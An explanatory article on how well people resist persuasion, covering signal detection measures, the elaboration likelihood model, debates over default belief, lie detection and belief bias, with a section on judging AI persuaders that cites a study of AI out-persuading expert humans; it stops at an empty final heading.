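# Human limits in resisting persuasion, and machines that persuade better than people

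## What does it mean to resist persuasion well?

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, favours or does by communicating with them. Teachers, salespeople, campaigners, scammers and friends all practise it. The ancient Greeks taught it as rhetoric, and social psychologists have studied it for most of a century, often to learn what makes a speaker succeed. For listeners, the question is how well they can keep true beliefs and give up false ones while someone skilled is trying to change their minds. Conversational AI has made that question more pressing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint since revised, reports that AI systems shifted people's views further than expert human persuaders did.

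### Beliefs, attitudes and manipulation

A belief is a view about what is true, while an attitude is how far someone favours or opposes something. The view that a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a belief, which evidence can support or refute, and opposition to a higher minimum wage is an attitude. People base their attitudes partly on their beliefs, so the two often change together, but a listener might stop believing that the policy reduces employment and still oppose it because she dislikes governments setting wages.

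Some writers use "persuasion" only for its fair forms. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. A broader sense that also includes unfair means is more useful for studying listeners, who have to cope with both. In this sense, manipulation is the part of persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement of reasons.

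A doctor who wants a patient to start on a drug can describe the trial results and side effects, answer his questions and leave him to decide. This is persuasion by reasons, because if he spotted a flaw in the trials, he could refuse for that reason. She could instead overstate the benefits. Or she could let him see that a refusal would upset her, so that he takes the drug to stay on good terms with her while still doubting that it is the best course. The philosophers Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treated a case much like that as manipulation. The patient takes the same drug whichever method she uses, and he may be right to take it.

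Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Most of the candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion, and all of them face awkward cases. Nagging can be manipulative even though it is easy to notice and need not involve a trick. A graphic film about texting at the wheel works on the viewer's feelings, yet it is not obviously manipulative. Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023) describes a subtler kind of case. Suppose a doctor sincerely thinks a drug works but knows of an early trial that found no benefit. She doesn't tell her patient about this genuine result because she fears it would mislead him. Everything she tells him is true, but she has chosen the evidence he reasons from. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation",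 and a listener is unlikely to detect it from the conversation alone.

### Accepting what is false and rejecting what is true

A listener can go wrong by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one. The second error is easier to overlook because she goes on thinking what she thought before. A listener who believed nothing she was told could never be deceived, but she also couldn't be taught anything.

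Discrimination is the ability to accept true claims and good arguments more often than false claims and bad arguments. It differs from general scepticism, which is a readiness to reject claims whether they are true or false. Suppose three people each hear 100 true claims and 100 false ones.

| Listener | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Judgements correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
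| A | 80 | 60 | 60% | 0.59 |
| B | 60 | 37 | 61.5% | 0.59 |
| C | 80 | 37 | 71.5% | 1.17 |

B seems much harder to fool than A, since B accepted 37 falsehoods and A accepted 60. But B also rejected 40 true claims, twice as many as A.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, a framework for judgements made on noisy evidence that psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s. Applied to claims, it works like this. Every claim gives the listener some impression of plausibility. True claims seem more plausible on average, but the impressions scatter, so that some falsehoods sound better than some truths. The listener sets a threshold somewhere on this scale and accepts whatever lands above it. Her answers therefore depend on where she has put the threshold and on how far apart the true and the false claims lie, on average, in her impressions. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is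 the distance between those two averages, counted in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. A share of one half gives 0, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller shares negative ones. For the three listeners:

- A: z(0.80) − z(0.60) = 0.842 − 0.253 ≈ 0.59
- B: z(0.60) − z(0.37) = 0.253 − (−0.332) ≈ 0.59
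- C: z(0.80) − z(0.37) = 0.842 − (−0.332) ≈ 1.17

B is more sceptical than A but no better at telling true claims from false ones. B has the same impressions as A but demands more of a claim before accepting it. C is better at telling true from false, with about twice the separation between impressions of true claims and impressions of false ones.

A companion measure, c, locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is minus half the sum of the same two z-values, so a positive value means a lean towards answering "false". A scores −0.55, B 0.04 and C −0.25, so C, the best judge of the three, is more trusting than B.

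Simpler scores don't show this. A researcher who tested the three on false claims alone would find B and C equally good. Percentage correct can also mislead, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows with a memory test in which people say whether they have seen a face before. One participant recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones; another recognises 98% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 50% of the new ones. Overall, they score 84% and 74% correct, yet both have a d′ of about 2. Calculating d′ assumes that the two sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width. Real data often don't, and researchers can then use alternatives that assume less.

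Whether B's caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how many of the claims in circulation are false. High suspicion makes sense when reading a stranger's email about an inheritance, but not when reading a railway timetable.

People do make the less visible error of doubting true claims. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. Participants told the two apart well, with a difference in ratings of 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d, not d′). But they were better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, by 0.32 on the same measure. Political disagreement made them more sceptical of a headline but had no clear effect on how well they told true from false. These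 participants were judging short news items with nobody there to answer their doubts, so the result is little guide to how they would fare against a determined persuader. The stories that fact-checkers debunk may also be easier to spot than the average falsehood.

A person's threshold for accepting claims can also vary from one claim to another. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) distinguish a person's general threshold from "myside bias", a lower threshold for claims that suit her views. They conclude that improving people's ability to tell true from false may help those who lack that ability, but would probably do little for those who accept almost everything or whatever their own side says.

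### Two routes to a changed mind

How well a listener tells good arguments from bad ones also depends on how much thought she gives to the message. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argued that "elaboration", meaning how much the listener thinks about the message's content, affects whether she is swayed by its substance or by the speaker's appearance and demeanour.

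When elaboration is high, people take what Petty and Cacioppo called the central route. They examine the arguments and compare them with what they already know, and the thoughts they have in response determine whether they change their attitude. When elaboration is low, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness. For example, a voter listening to an economist who favours rent control might ask whether the cities in his examples resemble her own if she is interested in the issue and has time to think about it. If she is tired and only half-listening, she may agree with him because he is an economist.

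The central route asks a good deal of a listener:

- **Motivation.** She has to care enough to make the effort, because the outcome affects her or because she enjoys thinking.
- **Ability.** She needs some knowledge of the subject, and a mind free of distraction.
- **Time.** Checking an argument takes longer than hearing it.

The peripheral route needs very little of these. The voter only has to notice the cue and have some rule of thumb for it. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most listening falls between them. The same feature can also work in several ways. The economist's title may stand in for an argument when the voter is not thinking, or it may prompt her to listen more closely. If she is already thinking hard, it becomes one more piece of evidence to weigh.

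According to the model, attitudes formed through careful thought last longer, resist later attacks better and guide behaviour more than those based on cues. But the central route can still lead to poor judgement. Petty and Cacioppo allowed for biased elaboration, in which a listener thinks hard but all her thoughts run in one direction. Cues can also be a good guide. For example, most people's best reason for trusting a bridge is that engineers built it, and that is quite a good reason.

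Lack of time seems to damage discrimination in particular. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports an experiment in which people judged true and false headlines either at their own pace or in a hurry. Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6% under time pressure. In a signal-detection analysis, hurried participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more trusting or suspicious overall. The loss of three points is modest, but it may be larger for messages longer than a headline.

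The model has held up fairly well. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects, which broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. Critics object that the model is hard to prove wrong because the same feature can be a cue, an argument or a source of bias. Supporters of a rival account, the unimodel, hold that a single process handles both easy and hard information. On either view, the listener still needs motivation, ability and time.

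### How researchers measure persuasion

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is a good model of a modern persuasion experiment. In the parts on attitudes, participants first rated their agreement with a British policy stance on three 0–100 scales, which the researchers averaged. As participants arrived, software randomly assigned each of them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, after which participants rated the stance again. In September 2026 the researchers asked them for the same ratings once more.

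Each step removes a rival explanation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is hard to attribute to who was in which group. The first rating lets researchers adjust for each person's starting view. The neutral chat controls for the effects of chatting and of answering the same questions twice. If agreement rose from 40 to 53 among people who talked to a persuader, and from 40 to 43 among people who talked to the neutral chatbot, the persuasive effect would be 10 percentage points (pp), not 13.

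An average effect of 10 percentage points is large for one conversation, but smaller than it may sound. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of the audience by 50 while the others stayed put, so it does not mean that a tenth of them changed sides. Simon compares a shift of this size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. Starting points also matter, since someone already at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points.

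An average can also hide large changes in individual views. Among participants who at first opposed the stance, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% supported it after talking to an AI, against 24–34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. These figures don't subtract the share who switched after the neutral chat, so they include anyone who would have switched anyway.

The immediate effect also doesn't show how long the change lasts. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. A study that ended on the first day would have missed this decline. The remaining effect is some evidence against the suspicion that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

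Changing someone's answer on an attitude scale is also different from changing what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work that found no correlation between AI persuasion's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so they ran a separate experiment on charitable giving. They measured the share of a £1 bonus that people gave away, so one percentage point was one penny.

The persuasive effect is also limited as a measure of resistance because it records how far people moved but not whether they should have. Suppose two listeners each shift by 10 points, one after hearing sound evidence that was new to her and the other after hearing invented statistics. Their ratings look identical, though only the first listener has done well. Similarly, a participant who does not move may have seen through a bad argument or ignored a good one. To tell these people apart, researchers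 have to know which claims are true, or which arguments are sound, and then check whether listeners respond to the difference.

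## Do people believe what they are told by default?

Descartes thought that understanding a claim and judging it are separate steps, so a person can hold a claim in mind without taking a view, then accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that to understand a claim is already to accept it, and that any doubt comes afterwards. If Spinoza was right, a tired or distracted listener will believe some things merely because she never got round to rejecting them, whereas on Descartes's view she can leave a claim undecided until she has time to check it. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested these views in experiments, and psychologists still argue about the results.

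### The case that acceptance comes first

Gilbert sided with Spinoza. He thought that people briefly believe a claim in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* explains the difference between the Cartesian and Spinozan models in terms of tags in memory. On the Cartesian model, people store a new claim untagged and mark it "true" or "false" once they have evaluated it. On the Spinozan model, they tag only false claims, because anything untagged passes for true. If people are interrupted before they finish tagging, the Cartesian model therefore predicts worse memory for both truths and falsehoods, while the Spinozan model predicts that they will remember falsehoods as truths but not truths as falsehoods.

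Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested whether people believe what they are told by default, using vocabulary participants could not have known. Participants read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "a tica is a fox", and after each one saw the word "true" or "false". On some trials they also had to respond to a tone as fast as they could. Later they tried to recall which statements had been true. The tone made little difference to accuracy on true statements, which was 55% without it and 58% with it. For false statements, accuracy fell from 55% without the tone to 35% with it.

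The best-known experiment appeared in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), by Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone. Participants played the part of a trial judge and read two crime reports as the text crawled across a screen. Black text was true and red text was false, and the participants knew this. In one report the red statements made the crime sound worse, and in the other they made it sound milder. While reading, half the participants also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. Everyone then recommended prison terms of between 0 and 20 years. The essay *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?* gives the averages:

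| Readers | False statements made the crime worse | False statements made it milder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 years |
| Undistracted | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 year |

Statements that the distracted readers knew to be false changed the prison sentences they gave by more than five years. In a third experiment, the researchers rushed readers instead of distracting them with digits, and asked how much they liked a college student. False information swayed the rushed readers too.

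### Trusting speakers and familiar claims

Gilbert's theory is about single statements. The communication researcher Timothy Levine made a related argument about speakers in *Truth-Default Theory* (2014). He holds that people normally assume that others are honest, without considering that they might be lying. They start to consider this when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, an inconsistent story, a claim that contradicts known facts or a warning from someone else. Even then, they conclude that the speaker is lying only if the evidence seems strong enough.

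People are poor at spotting lies when they watch and listen to strangers. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled studies with 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they leaned towards belief. Those two figures give a d′ of about 0.20, roughly a third of the value for listeners A and B in the earlier example.

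Levine defends the default on the grounds that most people tell the truth most of the time. Suppose 90% of what a listener hears is honest. If she judged each statement as well as the average participant in Bond and DePaulo's studies, she would be right about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%). If she believed everything, she would be right 90% of the time. But believing everything would serve her badly if her main source of information were trying to mislead her.

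The 54% figure is also weak evidence of how well people detect lies they can investigate. The judges usually saw a short statement from a stranger and could not ask around or look anything up. When Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked students how they had uncovered a lie in their own lives, most described finding out afterwards, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Few had relied on the liar's manner alone.

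Repetition also makes people more likely to believe a statement. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that people rated trivia statements as more likely to be true if they had seen them in earlier sessions. Many later experiments have confirmed this "illusory truth effect". The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

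In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that people gave higher truth ratings to repeated falsehoods even when they knew the right answer, for example that a sari is not a Scottish skirt. But knowledge does help people who use it early enough. When Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) asked some participants to judge each statement's accuracy when they first read it, repetition no longer made falsehoods more believable to those who knew the facts. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that repetition had no effect on belief in absurd claims, such as that the earth is a perfect square, but it did increase belief in claims that were only slightly plausible.

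Familiarity can't fully explain how coming across a claim in passing affects belief. In three preregistered experiments, *Illusory implications* tested whether a claim affects belief in other statements that follow from it. Participants who saw the false statement that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 were then more inclined to accept that it went ahead during the two world wars, a statement they had not seen. Ratings rose or fell according to what the original claim implied, whereas familiarity should only have raised them. The paper concludes that Gilbert was broadly right and that people believe what they read by default. A Cartesian could reply that nobody had told these participants to doubt the statements, and that believing a mundane claim about cycling is reasonable when there is no sign of deception.

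### The case that listeners are on guard

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that Gilbert's results depended on the kind of falsehood he used. If you learn that a tica is not a fox, you still have no idea what a tica is, so you can only remember the original sentence with a "false" tag, which you may later forget. But learning that somebody does not own a television tells you quite a lot about him, and you can remember that impression directly, without a tag.

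In one experiment, 20 students saw a series of faces, each with a statement about the person and a note of whether it was true. As in Gilbert's experiment, a tone sometimes interrupted them. The interruption made students misremember false statements as true only when knowing that a statement was false revealed little about the person, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast".

A second experiment, with 16 students, tested Gilbert's further claim that people treat a statement as true while they are waiting to find out whether it is. The students read, for example, that a person thinks things turn out for the best, and then had to decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters such as "optimist" was a word. People recognise words faster when the idea is already active in their minds. The students took 626 milliseconds on average if they knew the statement to be true, 698 if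 they didn't yet know, and 721 if they knew it to be false. If they had believed the uncertain statements, the first two figures should have been about equal. The samples are small and reaction times are only an indirect sign of belief, but the results contradict a clear prediction of Gilbert's theory.

Part of the apparent bias towards truth may also come from the answers researchers allow. *Descartes versus Spinoza* reports that people who had to answer "true" or "false" leaned towards "true", as in earlier studies, but that the bias disappeared when people could say they were undecided.

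Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a belief. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum holds that merely representing a statement in your mind makes you believe it, so that anyone who reads "dogs are made of paper" believes it for an instant. *Biased by our imaginings* objects that calling something a belief is supposed to help explain how it behaves, which it no longer does if the word covers states so unlike ordinary beliefs. For the study of persuasion, a belief formed this way matters only if some of it lasts until the listener judges or acts.

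Another argument starts from evolution. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and deceit. Sperber, Clément and colleagues claim in *Epistemic vigilance* (2010) that people therefore have a set of mental mechanisms for checking what they hear and who is telling them. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, a co-author, developed the idea in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that if listeners were easy to fool, speakers would exploit them until listening did them more harm than good, and they would stop. Since people still listen, he concludes, they must be fairly good at protecting themselves.

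Mercier concludes that people are more stubborn than gullible. He thinks that by default they reject whatever clashes with their existing views, unless they get good arguments or signs of trustworthiness. If being open takes effort, a tired or distracted person should fall back on what she already believed, which is the opposite of what Gilbert predicted.

Mercier's evidence comes largely from history and mass persuasion. For example, Adena and colleagues (2015) found that radio propaganda in Nazi Germany increased support for antisemitic policies in places with a long history of antisemitism but backfired elsewhere. Studies of advice-taking give similar results on a smaller scale. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people who received someone else's estimate of a quantity gave their own first guess more weight than the advice, which made them less accurate. Pfänder and Altay's finding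 that people doubt true news more than they believe false news also fits Mercier's view.

### Each side on the other's evidence

Defenders of vigilance have a good answer to Gilbert's experiments. As Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann note, most of the evidence for his model comes from invented facts. Participants knew nothing about ticas or the accused men, so they couldn't compare the statements with anything. Gilbert had in effect removed the most useful check people have, and participants had to rely on remembering whether each statement had been labelled true or false.

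People seem to reject falsehoods quickly when they have relevant knowledge. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) describes several studies, including one by Richter and colleagues, in which reading a false statement made it harder to give a positive response in a separate task immediately afterwards. Readers appear to have rejected the statement without trying to.

Pantazi and colleagues' own experiments fit neither side's view well. They played 74 Belgian students versions of Gilbert's crime reports in which an actor read the true statements and an actress the false ones, or the other way round. The students knew which speaker to disbelieve, and half of them also had to count the forms of the French verb *avoir* as they listened. The false statements affected judgements of the criminals whether or not the students were counting. A close copy of the original on-screen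 experiment, with 43 students, gave the same result. The false statements also affected judgements in a version with equal numbers of true and false statements and no distraction.

This counts against Gilbert's explanation. If people reject falsehoods in a second, effortful step, those with attention to spare should have rejected them. Street and Kingstone (2016) similarly argue that, on the Spinozan account, the bias should be strongest at first and fade as people evaluate what they have heard. The failure to find an effect of distraction is not conclusive, though. In the on-screen experiment, distracted students responded correctly on only 18% of the digit trials, so some may have largely ignored the digits.

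But the results also suggest that vigilance may not protect people. The students had clear instructions, reliable labels and nothing else to do, and they were still harsher on a man because of statements they knew to be false. They labelled new statements "false" more often than "true", so they weren't simply calling everything true. Pantazi and colleagues think the problem arises after comprehension, when people remember what a statement said but lose track of its source or label. If so, a listener could reject a claim when she hears it and still draw on it later. The bias was much weaker in a further experiment that presented the statements one at a time instead of as part of a story. People may find it easier to remember the label of an isolated sentence, or a coherent story may seem truer.

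The illusory truth effect is a problem for Mercier too, because it shows people failing to use knowledge they have. Low lie-detection scores are a smaller problem for him, because a liar's face and voice reveal little and the experiments gave judges hardly any other evidence.

Gilbert's supporters have to explain why so much propaganda fails if people believe what they are told by default. Something must override the default, and the obvious candidate is what the audience already thinks. Political persuaders usually address people who have views on the subject and have heard the other side, whereas the experiments on default belief mostly used claims about trivia or strangers. No single experiment settles the matter, but the two sets of findings are compatible if people are most open to a claim when they know little about the subject, hear no objection and see no reason for the speaker to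 lie. People with settled views are harder to move even when the persuader is right, so Mercier's evidence is better evidence of general scepticism than of an ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### Checking a speaker who is a machine

A listener can check a claim against what she knows, and she can also ask whether the speaker means well, has anything to lose by lying, has been right before and understands the subject. Researchers have tested most of these checks on human speakers. We largely have to infer how well they would work against an AI that is fluent on every subject, has no visible interests and loses nothing when it is wrong.

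Sperber and his co-authors argue that the main danger in relying on others comes from their interests and honesty rather than their competence. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already preferred information from a kind speaker to information from a nasty one. From about four, children understood that what a liar said was false. But in the studies of lying, the experimenters had told the children that the speaker was a liar or meant to deceive them. People talking to a chatbot usually get no such warning. Whoever wrote its instructions may want to sell them something or win their vote, but that person isn't in the conversation, and a listener who looks for a motive in the chatbot itself won't find one. So the most common prompt for suspicion in Levine's theory, an apparent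 motive to deceive, is missing.

**What the speaker has to lose.** Confidence is informative when people lose something by being confident and wrong. Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that mock jurors believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one until they learned that the confident witness had made a mistake. After that, they trusted her less than a witness who had also made a mistake but had been unsure about that point. A person who expects this has a reason to admit doubt. A chatbot can state a falsehood as firmly as a truth without losing a friend or a job. The company behind it may lose customers, but only if people notice the error and trace it to the company. A chatbot's confidence is therefore weaker evidence than a colleague's, but people can't tell this from the wording.

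One way people decide whether to believe a speaker is by checking the speaker's past record. In experiments with young children, most four-year-olds trusted a speaker who had been accurate over one who had not, while three-year-olds were less selective. People can also judge machines this way, but it may lead them to trust a machine too much. Someone who has had months of sound answers from an AI about recipes and spreadsheets has good reason to trust the next one, but the same system, with different instructions, might be arguing for a conclusion that somebody else chose. She also counts only the errors she noticed, and people often miss an AI's false claims.

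A person who talks easily about tax law probably knows a fair amount about it, because learning to do so takes years. People also tend to sound like amateurs outside their expertise, as when a tax lawyer gives medical advice. A language model writes just as smoothly about subjects on which it is unreliable, so its fluency is a poor guide to whether a particular claim is right. If people treat statements that are easy to process as more likely to be true, as the research on repetition suggests, clear prose may even make the model's errors more convincing. But people would also be wrong to ignore the model altogether, because it can often supply correct information they lack.

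**Fit with what one knows.** A listener can check a claim against what she already knows, whoever is speaking. The four-year-olds who trusted an accurate speaker still ignored her when she contradicted what they had seen for themselves. The check should work as well on a machine as on a person, but the listener has to know something about the subject and use that knowledge when she first meets the claim. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies Gilbert's model to people looking up health information, who may be stressed or short of time and so never get past automatic acceptance. The experiments by Pantazi and colleagues suggest that more time would not be enough. If a patient tells a conversational persuader that a treatment sounds wrong to her, it can offer a reason why her earlier belief was mistaken, and she then has to decide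 whether the reason is any good.

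## How well do people judge arguments?

People judge arguments fairly well when they care about the answer and have all the relevant information. They do worse when they already agree with the conclusion or are distracted. Being good at logic also doesn't enable them to tell whether a statistic is real.

### Telling strong arguments from weak ones

Much of the evidence that people can judge arguments comes from experiments that vary the quality of the arguments but keep the conclusion the same. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) had 145 University of Missouri students listen to a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Every version contained eight arguments. The strong arguments used statistics and other data, such as a claim that these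 exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak ones relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the message's author who had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

The researchers told half the students that changes would start the following year and so affect them, and the other half that nothing would change for ten years. They also led some students to believe that the report came from a class at a local high school, and others that it came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Afterwards everyone rated the exam. The scores below are standardised, and higher numbers mean a more favourable view.

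| Start of the exam | Source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year | School class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years | School class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

A comparison group of 18 students who heard no tape scored −0.18. Among students who expected to sit the exam, those who heard strong arguments scored about 1.1 units higher on average than those who heard weak ones, while the source made a difference of only 0.1. Among students who would have graduated long before the exam began, the quality of the arguments made a difference of 0.3 and the source 0.7. The students with something at stake responded as good listeners should, because strong arguments persuaded them even when they thought schoolchildren had written them, and weak arguments didn't, even when attributed to a distinguished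 commission.

The students who recalled more of the arguments were no more likely to agree with them, so their agreement probably depended on what they thought of the arguments as they listened.

The experiment is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks because of how the researchers chose the strong arguments. They asked other students to think about a pool of arguments, and labelled an argument "strong" if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) criticises this definition and cites an objection by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. If "strong" arguments failed to persuade people who were thinking hard, researchers would conclude that they had chosen the wrong arguments and would keep the theory. The Missouri result shows that attentive students like the arguments that other attentive students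 liked, but not whether those arguments were sound.

*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* found that the usual "strong" arguments also combine two qualities, how desirable the promised result is and how well the argument supports the claim that it will happen. Higher test scores across a university, for example, are both more desirable than one friend's career and better supported by evidence. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied the two qualities separately in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* and found that texts promising more desirable effects were more persuasive. A listener who responds mainly to the size of the promise would therefore look discerning in the original experiment, but a salesman could easily persuade her by promising more.

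Caring about an issue doesn't always help people judge arguments. Johnson and Eagly pooled the research on involvement and found that its effect depends on why people care. People who expected the outcome to affect them, as in the Missouri study, generally responded more to the quality of the arguments, while people whose values were involved were harder to persuade in general. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* calls even the results for practical stakes "somewhat unstable".

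### When the right answer wins

Problems with a provably correct answer avoid the difficulty of defining a strong argument. The best known is the Wason selection task. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing E, K, 4 and 7. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the E, or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but nothing on the back of the 4 could.

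Moshman and Geil (1998) gave a version of this task to college students. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, but 75% of groups of five or six did. Averaging the members' opinions could not have produced this result, since most people start out wrong. Somebody had to explain why the 7 mattered, and the others had to see that the explanation was better than their own.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether groups solve reasoning problems because the most confident member gets her way and happens to be right. They gave people written arguments against their answers, with no sign of how sure the writer was. Many people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but hardly anyone switched the other way. Those who had been very sure of a wrong answer were as likely to give it up as those who had doubted it. In face-to-face discussions, the member with the correct answer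 nearly always convinced the rest, even if somebody else was more confident.

People discriminated between arguments in the full sense, because they moved towards good ones and resisted bad ones. But the problems made this unusually easy. They included all the information people needed, and anyone who doubted the explanation could go through it again and see that it worked. Few people were attached to the idea of turning over the 4, either.

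### Accepting bad arguments for believable conclusions

When people do have a view about the conclusion, it gets in the way of judging the argument. Psychologists call this belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, studied it with arguments that have two premises and a conclusion. Take these premises:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
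- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, since the cheap ones can't be, but most people find that conclusion hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because the premises would still hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. But that conclusion is obviously true, so the gap in the argument is easy to miss.

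The researchers told participants to assume that the premises were true and to accept a conclusion only if it had to follow. These are the percentages who accepted each kind of argument:

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

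In the first experiment, participants who believed the conclusion were exactly as likely to accept an invalid argument as a valid one. The later experiments changed the order of the terms, and the third also put more stress on logical necessity. The acceptance rate for invalid arguments with believable conclusions fell, but only to about two-thirds. In every experiment, when participants disbelieved the conclusion, they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 38 to 49 percentage points.

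People may scrutinise an argument only if they dislike its conclusion. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, call this the selective scrutiny account. They compare it with a rival account, in which people check the argument but misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, thinking it is enough for the conclusion to be compatible with the premises. Evans and colleagues had some participants think aloud, and the recordings give selective scrutiny only limited support. Participants turned back to the premises slightly more often when the conclusion was unbelievable, but not often enough to explain the large differences in how often they accepted believable and unbelievable conclusions. About a quarter of them worked forwards from the premises to the conclusion, and even they accepted 54% of the invalid arguments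 with believable conclusions.

Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) proposed a simpler explanation based on signal detection. They asked people how confident they were in each judgement, and inferred that a believable conclusion lowers the threshold for calling an argument valid without making people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Other researchers dispute their analysis. If Dube and colleagues are right, belief bias in logic resembles the "myside bias" that Hubeny and colleagues describe for news.

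Belief bias is partly sensible outside the laboratory. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, so someone who is sure that all cigarettes are addictive has good grounds to doubt that all addictive things are expensive. The experiment ruled this out by asking people to assume the premises were true, which they rarely have to do in ordinary life. But the same habit protects false beliefs just as well as true ones. Accepting a bad argument because its conclusion sounds right is harder to defend, since many false conclusions sound right too. A persuader can exploit this by leading a listener through a series of small steps, each of which sounds plausible but doesn't quite follow from the one before.

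### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

People who don't want to judge each argument can go by how many there are. Petty and Cacioppo (1984) again asked students to consider a comprehensive exam, this time giving them three or nine written arguments for it, either all strong or all weak. When the exam was ten years off, nine arguments persuaded students more than three did, and their quality made little difference. When the exam would affect the students themselves, quality mattered much more. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones, presumably because a longer list gave them more to object to.

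Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn from experience to judge a case by counting its arguments. This rule is reasonable if good cases tend to be longer and more detailed, because length is then a sign of strength. But anyone who can easily produce weak arguments can make a case look strong to people who are barely reading it.

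An earlier experiment gave a different result. Chaiken (1980) found that people who were highly involved in the issue were more persuaded by six arguments than by fewer, while the number made no difference to uninvolved people, who went by how likeable the speaker was. The two findings are compatible if uninvolved people use whichever cue is easiest to notice. Chaiken's participants had a likeable or unlikeable speaker to go on, while Petty and Cacioppo's had little except the number of arguments. Her involved participants may have responded to six arguments because the arguments were reasonable. On this reading, a half-attentive listener will predictably take some shortcut, but it is difficult to say in advance which one.

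### When people can't argue back

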